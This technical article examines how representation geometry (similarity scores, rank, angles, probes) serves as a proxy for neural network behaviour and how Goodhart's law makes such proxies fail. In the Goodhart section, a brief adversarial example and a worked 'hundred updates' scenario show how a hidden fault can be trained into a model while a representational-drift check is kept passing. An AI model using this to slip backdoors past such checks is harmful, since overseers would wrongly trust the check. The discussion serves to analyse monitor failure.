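# Representation geometry as a proxy for neural network behaviour, and how the proxy fails

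## What is being measured, what does it stand for, and where does Goodhart's law come in?

Representation geometry is the way a neural network's internal responses to different inputs are arranged, meaning the distances and angles between them and the number of directions they spread over. Researchers measure it in language models and image classifiers, and neuroscientists do much the same with recordings from brains. They usually want to learn what the system does with its inputs, so the geometry serves as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is easier to obtain. A proxy can be a poor guide from the start, or it can start as a good guide and become worse once people select or train for it. Goodhart's law, a remark from monetary economics that machine-learning researchers have adopted, describes the second kind of failure.

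### Layers, activations and the matrix of representations

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and outputs another. These outputs are the layer's activations, one for each of its units, and the activations for a single network input make up that input's representation at that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), collects these representations in a matrix R, with one row for each of the N inputs and one column for each of the layer's D units. For a thousand input sentences and a layer of 4,096 units, R contains about four million numbers.

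The geometry is anything that can be measured about the rows of R, treated as N points in D-dimensional space. It depends on both the network and the inputs. Replacing the thousand sentences with a thousand lines of code may change all the distances, angles and ranks, even if the network stays the same.

The table lists properties that researchers often measure, each with the conclusion about function that people tend to draw from it.

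| Property | What researchers compute | What they take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two networks | A similarity score, such as CKA (which correlates two tables of pairwise similarities between inputs) or Procrustes similarity (which first rotates one set of points onto the other) | The networks do the same thing in the same way |
| Dimension | Effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the points occupy | The layer carries much information, or little |
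| Spread | Isotropy, the evenness of the points over all directions | The representations will serve many tasks |
| Angles | The cosine between two vectors, or between a vector and a "concept" direction | The network treats two things as related |
| Separability | The accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a property from the activations | The network knows the property, or uses it |
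| Drift | The distance between a model's representations before and after an update | The update did, or did not, change behaviour |

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between hidden states resemble distances along a tree, with lower values being more tree-like. On prompts from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the median at the final layer was 0.665 for a base model and 0.422 for a related model specialised for coding. The paper interprets the gap as a trace of training, and warns that a low value for one model is weak evidence of how well that model performs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more hopeful about predicting behaviour from geometry, but concedes that a collapse in rank and a shift in the surface on which the representations lie could each explain the same pattern of failures,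 so a useful measure has to distinguish such explanations.

### What "function" can mean

Much confusion about these proxies arises because "what the network does", in the right-hand column of the table, covers three different things: what it outputs now, what it could do after further training, and which internal information it uses to produce its outputs.

Present outputs are the easiest to pin down. Suppose two classifiers receive the same N inputs and each gives a probability to every class. Write O and O′ for their tables of probabilities, and q for accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues set out many ways to compare the tables, of which three will do here:

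- Accuracy difference = |q(O) − q(O′)|.
- Disagreement rate = the share of the N inputs on which the two networks' top classes differ.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence = (1/2N) Σᵢ [KL(Oᵢ ‖ Aᵢ) + KL(O′ᵢ ‖ Aᵢ)], where Aᵢ is the average of the two networks' probabilities for input i, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

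Some measures of how differently two networks behave miss more than others. Suppose two classifiers each get 90 of 100 inputs right and have no errors in common. Their accuracy difference is zero, but they disagree on 20 inputs, and a user who switched from one to the other would notice. Disagreement, in turn, ignores confidence. If one network gives a class 51% and its only rival 49%, while the other gives them 99% and 1%, the top class is the same and the disagreement is zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes confidence into account, and for that input it is about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69 (with natural logarithms).

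All three depend on the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks may agree only because the test inputs are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal their differences. Functional behaviour also includes what a network computes on such inputs, so a score on a fixed test set is itself something of a proxy, though a much closer one than anything in the table.

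Networks with the same outputs may respond differently to further training. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates this with the function y = |x|. A network can be built by hand so that a single weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. Ordinary training usually produces a network that fits the same curve over the training range but has no such weight. The paper fine-tuned both kinds of network on only the right half of the curve, repeatedly switching to a new slope and back, and checked what happened to the left half. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, provided that the new slope was not too far from the old one. The experiment extends *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compared networks that draw the same picture but have very different internal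 organisation. A geometric measure that distinguished such networks would be useless as a proxy for their present outputs but might be a good proxy for their future learning.

A property is decodable if one can reliably read it off a network's activations. Causal use also requires that changing how the network represents the property changes the output in the expected way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts a pattern of activity as a representation of something if it meets both conditions.

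Lampinen and colleagues also describe a case in which variance, a common geometric proxy for a feature's importance, is misleading. They trained a small network to compute two independent yes-or-no features of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It computed both perfectly on unseen inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%, although the network used a linear classification from that layer for both. Anyone judging by variance would have ranked the hard feature far below the easy one, and might have discarded it as noise, even though half of the network's task depended on it.

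### What kind of proxy geometry is

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, Neth distinguishes several kinds of proxy. A subset proxy counts only some of the things that matter, as step count does for health. A simplified proxy counts all of them but uses a cruder formula. A correlated proxy measures something else that people believe moves with the goal.

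Most geometric measures are correlated proxies. Effective rank, for example, may have risen and fallen with accuracy in the networks studied, but it is not a component of accuracy. Any such correlation is an empirical fact about those networks, and it may not hold if people change how they make or choose networks.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in 1971, when it replaced direct controls on lending with a system that relied on interest rates. The change was justified partly by his finding that the amount of money people wished to hold had a fairly stable relation to their incomes and interest rates. Within a couple of years, this relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's main measure, though it held for narrow money. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that most developed countries had similar trouble in 1972–74, and that the relation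 that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

Goodhart turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

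Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use a stricter definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The gap between variance and importance in Lampinen and colleagues' network does not meet this definition, because nobody had trained or selected the network for the variance of its features. Variance was already a bad proxy before any optimisation of the measure. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that representational and functional scores should not in general be expected to correlate, and this too holds for networks that nobody has optimised for either score.

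One can tell the two failures apart by asking whether the mismatch would appear in a network whose training and selection never involved the measure. If it would, the remedy is a better measure. If it appears only when the measure is optimised, a better measure may help for a while, but it will come under the same pressure once it becomes the target. When Lehman and Stanley invoke Goodhart's law, they reverse the usual roles, treating performance as the proxy and the quality of the representation as the neglected goal.

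Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the collapse can come about. The geometric examples here are invented.

- Regressional Goodhart: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors. The checkpoint with the highest effective rank out of a thousand probably owes some of its lead to the sample of inputs, and will do less well than its rank suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart: selection leads into a region where the old relation no longer holds. More even spread may go with better search results among ordinary models, but at perfectly even spread two paraphrases could lie as far apart as two unrelated sentences.
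- Causal Goodhart: someone acts on the proxy, or on something linked to it, in a way that does not carry over to the goal. Adding random activations that later layers ignore raises the effective rank and leaves every output as it was.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another party with different aims exploits the measure. A supplier who knows that the customer checks for drift can train a hidden fault into a model while keeping the drift small.

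The regressional case does not quite fit the strict definition, because the error is there before anyone selects. Selection changes the relation between measure and goal among the selected cases, by an amount that depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, they find only a very weak Goodhart effect. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, then a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scorers. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe three regimes as selection tightens: benign, where optimising the proxy still helps; weak, where the correlation fades towards zero; and strong, where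 the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm. They add that one cannot know the regime in advance when the goal is hard to define exactly. It is just as hard to know beforehand how thick the tail is for the discrepancy between, say, isotropy and general usefulness.

Optimising a proxy does not always do harm, even when the proxy leaves out half of what matters. In one of Neth's examples, the true value of a state is x + y and the proxy is x alone. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and x and y cannot be negative. Maximising the proxy drives y to zero and x to about 4.25. This lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25 if the state starts at x = y = 3, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it starts at x = y = 2.

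### A hundred updates

A made-up numerical example shows the difference between an imperfect proxy and one that optimisation has made uninformative. A developer has 100 candidate updates to a model, 10 of them harmful. A drift score measures how far each update moves the model's representations, and the developer rejects any update that scores above a threshold. This threshold rejects 8 of the 10 harmful updates and 18 of the 90 harmless ones.

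That leaves 74 updates that pass, of which 2 are harmful. The score is a mediocre detector, since more than two thirds of its alarms are false, but a pass is still informative because it lowers the risk of harm from 10% to 2.7%. The two misses are ordinary mismatch, which was present before any optimisation.

Now suppose the developer adds the drift score to the training objective, and training pushes every update under the threshold without changing what any of them does. All 100 updates pass, including the 10 harmful ones, so the chance that a passing update is harmful is 10%, the same as with no test. Eight more harmful updates pass than before, which is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. No update has become more harmful, but the danger is that a developer who still relies on the test's earlier results will believe the risk is 2.7%.

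The test is damaged less when training lowers only some of the flagged scores. If training brings half of the flagged updates of each kind under the threshold, 87 updates pass and 6 of them (6.9%) are harmful. In the adversarial case, only the makers of harmful updates lower their scores, so 82 updates pass and 10 of them (12.2%) are harmful. This is worse than having no test, because a pass is now slight evidence of harm and every update the developer rejects is harmless.

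The example depends on training being able to change the score without changing the model's behaviour. This is possible for some changes of geometry. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) notes that any invertible linear change to a hidden layer's activations leaves the model's predictions exactly the same if the layers that follow undo it.

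## How can networks that compute the same function have different geometry?

In a network with two linear layers and nothing between them, it is easy to see how the second layer can undo a change in the geometry of the hidden vectors. The first weight matrix, W₁, turns an input x into a hidden vector W₁x, and the second, W₂ (the readout), turns that into the output W₂W₁x. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden vector becomes QW₁x. The output is still the same for every input, because Q⁻¹Q cancels in W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x.

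### A network that subtracts

Let W₁ be the 2×2 identity matrix and W₂ = [1, −1], so the network subtracts its second input from its first. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give outputs 1 and −1. Their hidden vectors are the same as the inputs, which are at right angles, so the cosine between them is 0.

Inserting Q = [[1, 0.9], [0, 0.1]] leaves the hidden vector for (1, 0) unchanged but moves the one for (0, 1) to (0.9, 0.1), which raises their cosine to 0.9/√0.82, or about 0.994. The readout becomes W₂Q⁻¹ = [1, −19], which still gives −1 for the input (0, 1), because 0.9 − 19 × 0.1 = −1. Someone who looked only at the angles would think that the original network treats the two inputs as unrelated and that the altered one barely tells them apart, even though both networks give them opposite outputs.

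Networks with identical hidden geometry can also compute different functions. If we keep the original hidden layer but change the readout to [1, 1], the network adds its inputs instead of subtracting them.

An orthogonal Q only rotates or reflects, so it preserves every distance and angle, and any measure that depends only on them. A Q that stretches or shears changes the angles.

### What fixes the geometry in a linear network

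Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every two-layer linear network that reaches the lowest possible squared error on a given training set. They describe a network's geometry by its similarity table, which lists the inner product between the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs, and sort the solutions into four classes. X is the matrix of training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

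| Class of solution | What it minimises, besides training error | Similarity table |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations plus readout, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique, given the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | All the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique, given the training data |

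Both versions of the subtracting network are least-squares solutions, but neither has minimum norm. In the minimum-norm versions, the two hidden vectors point in exactly opposite directions, matching the outputs of 1 and −1. So the cosine between the hidden vectors for the same two inputs can be 0, 0.994 or −1 in networks that all subtract.

In one simulation by Braun and colleagues, a network learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy of plants, animals and objects. They found a general linear solution whose hidden activations form the outline of an elephant when plotted. Its similarity table is highly structured, but the structure is unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items are more similar the closer they are in the hierarchy. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. Two networks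 that compute the same function can therefore have different similarity tables even when the geometry of each is well determined.

In another experiment, networks wandered at random through the set of solutions. Correlations between similarity tables fluctuated unpredictably when the comparison included a least-squares solution, and stayed constant among minimum-norm solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working, although the network's outputs had not changed. Neuroscientists have also repeatedly seen neural responses drift while an animal's behaviour stays stable, and such drift need not mean that the function has changed.

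### Networks with ReLU units

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. It acts on each unit separately, so a general Q no longer cancels. Braun and colleagues list the exact changes that remain available:

- Permutation: reorder the units in a layer, along with their weights.
- Rescaling: multiply a unit's incoming weights by some α > 0 and its outgoing weights by 1/α.
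- Duplication: copy a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.
- Unused units: add units with any incoming weights and zero outgoing weights.

Permutation preserves distances and angles, but the other three can change them. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) show in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that some ReLU networks allow only permutation and rescaling, while others have hidden symmetries that are not on this list.

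How much these changes matter depends on the measure. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports an experiment that rescaled the hidden units of a small handwritten-digit classifier and compensated in the final layer. The predictions stayed identical, but about 28% of the hidden vectors' nearest neighbours changed. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) applies a similar rescaling, by factors between 0.5 and 2, to ten small networks throughout their training. It measures how winding a path the representations take during training by dividing the length of the path by the direct distance from start to finish. That ratio changed by only 2.4% on average. Path length and direct distance each fell by more than this, but the ratio changed little because they fell by similar proportions.

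Extra width restores much of the freedom that the nonlinearity removes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and asked how closely their similarity tables could correlate with an arbitrary reference table, such as one from brain recordings. They split a network's table into a part from features that the function needs and a part from features that cancel out or that the output layer does not use. Duplication and rescaling can make the second part arbitrarily large. As the layer widens, the range of possible correlations grows until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. If the test inputs are affinely independent, as they typically are when their number is at most the input dimension plus one, those limits are 1 and −1.

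The theorem guarantees this when the network has P(P−1)/2 − 1 more units than the function needs, where P is the number of test inputs. That is 4,949 extra units for 100 inputs and 499,499 for 1,000. A narrower network may be enough, and large distortions need far fewer extra units. But the theorem does not imply that a layer of ordinary width can reproduce any geometry on a large test set.

The best-known demonstration preserves the network's function less exactly. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted class to stay the same for every training image, but the class probabilities could change, and so could the predictions for new images. In a separate test,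 they used only changes that preserve the function exactly. The resulting similarity table no longer reflected the task, although these changes did not produce the elephant picture.

All of these networks were deliberately modified to have odd geometry, but differences in geometry can also arise unintentionally from how a network learned. Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw pictures. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and draws a skull. Another was trained by ordinary gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull. Each hidden unit's response across the canvas is itself an image, so the difference in organisation is visible at every step of the computation.

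### Why training may favour some geometries

A strange geometry can be possible without being likely. The altered subtracting network is fragile because it depends on a weight of −19 to recover a small difference between two nearly parallel vectors. If the weight of 0.1 in its first layer changes to 0, the output for (0, 1) jumps from −1 to 0.9. A change of the same size in the original network moves that output only to −0.9.

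Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one adds small random errors to all the weights, with the size of the errors suitably scaled between the two layers, the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖².

The readout multiplies any error in the first layer, and the hidden activations multiply any error in the readout, so a robust network keeps both small. The total sensitivity to these errors is 2 + 2 = 4 for the subtracting network and 1.82 + 362, or about 364, after Q is inserted. The version with a cosine of −1 has the lowest possible value, 2√2, or about 2.83. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sensitivity, and their similarity tables are unique. Pressure for robustness to weight errors therefore selects a geometry that reflects the task.

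Noise in the inputs does not favour one geometry over another, because the error it adds on average depends on ‖W₂W₁‖², and Q leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. Low test error does not determine the geometry either. The two subtracting networks agree on every input, so they get the same score on any test. Braun and colleagues show more generally that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include ones with nearly arbitrary geometry.

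Their experiments with ReLU networks on MNIST fit the theory reasonably well. Without noise, rescaled networks and networks with unused or duplicated units had the same test error as the originals, but they deteriorated faster as noise was added to the weights. Duplication did the least harm, because errors in the copies partly average out. Theiss and colleagues show a related result for networks with one hidden layer: under certain conditions, minimising the norm of the weights removes unneeded features and makes each remaining feature count in the similarity table in proportion to its contribution to the function.

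Braun and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training applies this kind of pressure. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, give a mechanism for deep linear networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, takes finite steps based on random samples of data. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty on the size of the gradients. Almost all networks that fit the data equally well have unaligned representations, but those that also minimise the penalty have the same representation in every layer, up to rotation and scale. This holds even for two networks of different width and depth that receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, shows the effect in six-layer linear networks trained on randomly transformed MNIST.

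The result is fragile. Ziyin and Chuang show that alignment fails if the two datasets contain different information, or if the training steps are infinitely small, in which case the geometry depends on the initial weights. It also fails under weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights. The effect of weight decay follows from the finding that minimum weight norm fixes the geometry. The minimum weight-norm table depends partly on the statistics of the inputs, so two networks that receive differently transformed inputs end up with different tables. Ziyin and Chuang put the CKA of real models at around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect alignment.

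Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, provide more encouraging evidence. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) studies a task in which the network must accumulate evidence according to context. Under standard training, every network settled on the same kind of internal dynamics, whatever its random seed or the scale of its initial weights. When the experimenters penalised similarity between networks, training produced networks that solved the task with oscillations instead. The regularity seen under standard training may therefore not hold if the training objective changes.

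### Must good solutions to hard tasks align?

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes the strongest claim that function constrains representation. Rosa Cao and Yamins had earlier argued on philosophical grounds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task should resemble each other. The new paper turns this argument into theorems, which rest on the following definitions.

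Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's, both measured before the nonlinearity. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, up to rescaling. A ReLU unit is "used" if its input changes sign across the data and its outgoing weights are not all zero. The hardness of a task, for a given architecture and layer, is the smallest number m of used units with which a network can reach a given loss.

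Suppose two networks solve the task and are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. If the earlier layer has d units and the task needs m of them, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units match one to one. For example, if the layer has 1,000 units and the task needs 600, at least 60% match. This is because each used unit puts a kink in the network's response where the unit's input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot move or remove a kink.

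A further theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer. If the networks are minimal, roughly meaning that no unit in a layer is redundant given the others, then every earlier layer in the comparison must be strongly aligned, apart from exceptions that occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that brains and artificial networks will probably inevitably resemble each other, provided that both are minimal solutions to hard tasks and that learning does not lead networks to the exceptions. They leave both conditions for future work.

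Even if the theorem's conditions hold, matching units may differ in scale, and one network may have more copies of a feature than another. Either difference changes distances and angles. Yamins and Nayebi accept this, and note that the irrelevant part of a similarity table can outweigh the part that the task determines. Their theory is about which features two networks share, so it does not justify relying on the raw geometric scores that researchers usually report.

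The version for approximate alignment also has a practical weakness. Its bound multiplies the squared mismatch at the final layer by L² for each layer it goes back, and nobody has calculated L for a standard architecture. If L were 2, going back ten layers would multiply the squared mismatch by about a million, so the guarantee would be useless unless the final layers matched almost exactly.

### Large trained models

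Theiss and colleagues dispute whether minimality is a fair assumption for large models. Developers tend to enlarge their models as they take on harder tasks, so the number of ways to implement the function need not shrink. Yamins and Nayebi answer that a model can have many parameters without having idle units in any given layer, and that larger models keep improving, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This is reasonable evidence that some of the new units are useful, but a layer could improve and still contain many near-copies. Yamins and Nayebi suggest pruning units or narrowing layers to see how many units the task needs. Until someone does this for large models, we can only guess whether the theorem is relevant to them.

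The theorems about linear networks do not carry over directly to language models either. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. The layers normalise the vector's length before they read it, which works the same way after a rotation but would not after the shear in the subtracting example. One can therefore rotate the activations between blocks and compensate in the weights without changing the output, and *QuaRot* (2024) describes a method for compressing language models that relies on this. The same rotation has to apply to the input embeddings, all the layers and the output head (*ARO*, 2026), which leaves much less freedom than choosing any Q at every layer. Models that use LayerNorm have even less freedom, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out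 one direction (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

The known exact freedom in the residual stream doesn't affect measures based on distances and angles, but it can distort measures that depend on individual coordinates. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated the activations of five language models and applied a standard method for counting the important directions in a representation. The method shuffles each coordinate separately to estimate how much variance would arise by chance, then keeps the directions whose variance exceeds that estimate. In a control that isolated the effect of the shuffling, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although neither the model's function nor the true spread of the activations had changed. Rotation-invariant scores stayed the same.

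Two separately trained models can differ by more than a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models with the same architecture mostly differ only by a rotation, but its evidence includes no model larger than Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution. It considers models that score each possible output by the inner product of an input vector and an output vector, as language models do at their last step. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and their vectors span the whole space, then their input vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. That map can be a shear, so the angles between input vectors can still differ.

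If the probabilities are only nearly the same, there is no such guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models in which both become almost certain of the same answer for each input. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their outputs shrinks towards zero, but no linear map relates their input vectors. The two models rank the unlikely answers differently, and the divergence gives those answers almost no weight. Image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, showed a similar pattern, with good accuracy but substantially different representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. In theory, extra width allows more ways to implement a function, but in practice it seems to have made training more consistent.

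## How well do similarity scores between networks track similarity of function?

When researchers say that two networks have similar representations, they usually mean that a similarity score between them is high. Three scores are especially common. All three compare the networks' representation matrices, R and S, for the same N inputs, with the mean subtracted from each column. The two networks can have different numbers of units.

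### CKA, RSA and Procrustes similarity

Linear CKA compares the two networks' similarity tables, RRᵀ and SSᵀ. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, treat each table as one long vector and take the cosine between the two:

CKA(R, S) = ‖RᵀS‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖SᵀS‖).

As before, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

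Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is older and comes from neuroscience. It uses a table of dissimilarities dᵢⱼ for each network, such as the Euclidean distance between the representations of inputs i and j, and correlates the two tables over all pairs of inputs, often by rank:

RSA(R, S) = corr(dᵢⱼ(R), dᵢⱼ(S)).

Procrustes similarity comes from fitting one set of points onto the other. If Q can be any rotation or reflection, the smallest squared mismatch is

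min ‖S − RQ‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖S‖² − 2‖RᵀS‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. (If one network has fewer units, one pads its matrix with zeros.) The corresponding similarity, ‖RᵀS‖∗ / (‖R‖ ‖S‖), also runs from 0 to 1. It is the same number as the normalised Bures similarity, which one can compute from the similarity tables alone.

Rotating either set of points, or enlarging it evenly, changes none of these scores, provided that RSA uses Euclidean distances. Many neuroscientists instead use correlations across units, which a rotation can change. Stretching the points unevenly or shearing them can change all three scores.

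The original subtracting network from the previous section and its sheared version compute the same function, but their linear CKA is only about 0.71 if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. The original has the same hidden layer as the network that adds its inputs, so the linear CKA between those two is exactly 1 even though they compute different functions.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for matching directions in the two sets of points regardless of their scale, gives a score that also ignores shears. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score that ignores shears becomes useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 4,096 units and 1,000 sentences, for example, it would give the same value for almost any pair of networks. The researchers also argue that scale is informative, because networks trained from different random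 starting weights tend to develop similar large principal components (the directions in which the representations vary most).

### A small component can carry the whole label

Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated components, a large one with variance 10 and a small one with variance 1. The label depends only on whether the small component is positive or negative, and the large component contains no information about it. If we delete the small component and compare the result with the original, we get

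- CKA = 10² / (√(10² + 1²) × 10) = 10/√101 ≈ 0.995
- Procrustes similarity = 10 / (√11 × √10) ≈ 0.95

By both scores, the representation has hardly changed, but the label can no longer be read from it better than by guessing. Deleting the large component instead leaves the label as readable as before, but lowers CKA to about 0.10 and Procrustes similarity to about 0.30.

Yamins and Nayebi point out that CKA is the more extreme of the two because it squares the singular values of RᵀS before adding them, whereas Procrustes similarity adds them unsquared. They also construct pairs of networks for which CKA is close to zero even though a linear map predicts one network's activations perfectly from the other's. So a low CKA does not show that two networks contain different information.

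### What the scores imply about linear decoding

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes the best theoretical case for these scores. Suppose a linear decoder is fitted to each network to predict a target z, one number per input, and the only penalty is on the size of the decoder's weights. The best decoders' predictions are then proportional to RRᵀz and SSᵀz, where R and S are the two networks' activation matrices, with one row per input. Harvey and colleagues multiply the two sets of predictions input by input, sum the products, and average this sum over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance. Once normalised, this average equals linear CKA.

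A high CKA between two networks implies a limited kind of functional similarity. If the next stage of processing is a linear reader with limited weights, and we know nothing about what it has to read, it would on average get similar results from either network. This is a sensible property for a score to have when a layer may serve many purposes.

But the average can be high even when the two decoders have zero agreement on one target. In the two-component example, the penalty on weights makes the decoder rely mostly on the large component, so a random target barely tests the small one. Agreement on the label is zero, but CKA can still be 0.995 because the label is only one of many possible targets.

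Harvey and colleagues show that penalising the size of the decoder's output, rather than its weights, gives CCA. CCA counts every direction equally, so the score in the example drops to about 0.71. The drawback is that this includes directions containing only noise.

For Procrustes distance (the square root of the smallest mismatch above), they prove bounds rather than an exact match. A small distance between suitably normalised representations guarantees that the decoders' predictions are close on average. The converse holds only if the difference between the two similarity tables is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose the tables are scaled so that each diagonal sums to 1, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.5. The average squared difference between predictions then lies between 0.125 and 0.875 if the tables differ in two directions, but between 0.0025 and 0.0175 if they differ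 equally in 100. In the second case, two networks can be far apart by Procrustes distance even though linear decoders would make similar predictions from them on average.

All of this concerns what a decoder could read from a representation, but the later layers of a trained network may use little of that information.

### Tests against behaviour

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) required a similarity score to respond to changes that affect function (sensitivity) and to ignore changes that do not (specificity). They tested sensitivity on BERT, an early language model from Google, by deleting principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference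 between two BERTs trained from different random seeds.

CKA did not reach that level until 97% of the components had been removed, by which time the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, reached it at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. However, PWCCA did badly on specificity. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT.

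To make the test quantitative, Ding and colleagues then took a set of representations, picked the most accurate one as a reference, and checked, for each score, whether representations further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What varied between the networks | Difference in accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
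|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | A probe that matches questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and number of deleted components (BERT) | A probe for film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | HANS, sentences that defeat a word-matching shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
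| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed (image classifiers) | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The first two rows are encouraging, but they come from sets with very large differences, such as early layers against late ones, and they measure function by a probe's accuracy rather than the network's own output. The HANS result is better evidence for the scores. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test sentences, and Ding and colleagues computed the scores only on ordinary sentences. The scores still partly predicted which networks would fail on the unusual sentences in HANS, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. In the last three rows, where accuracy varied less, the correlations are too weak to be of much use.

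*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader benchmark, covering 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a measure correlates with differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. The other four compare networks that ought to differ because of how they were trained, for instance on correct or random labels, or layers of the same network, which ought to be less alike the farther apart they are.

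No measure was consistently best. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. The best measure for image models was a little-used one that counts shared nearest neighbours.

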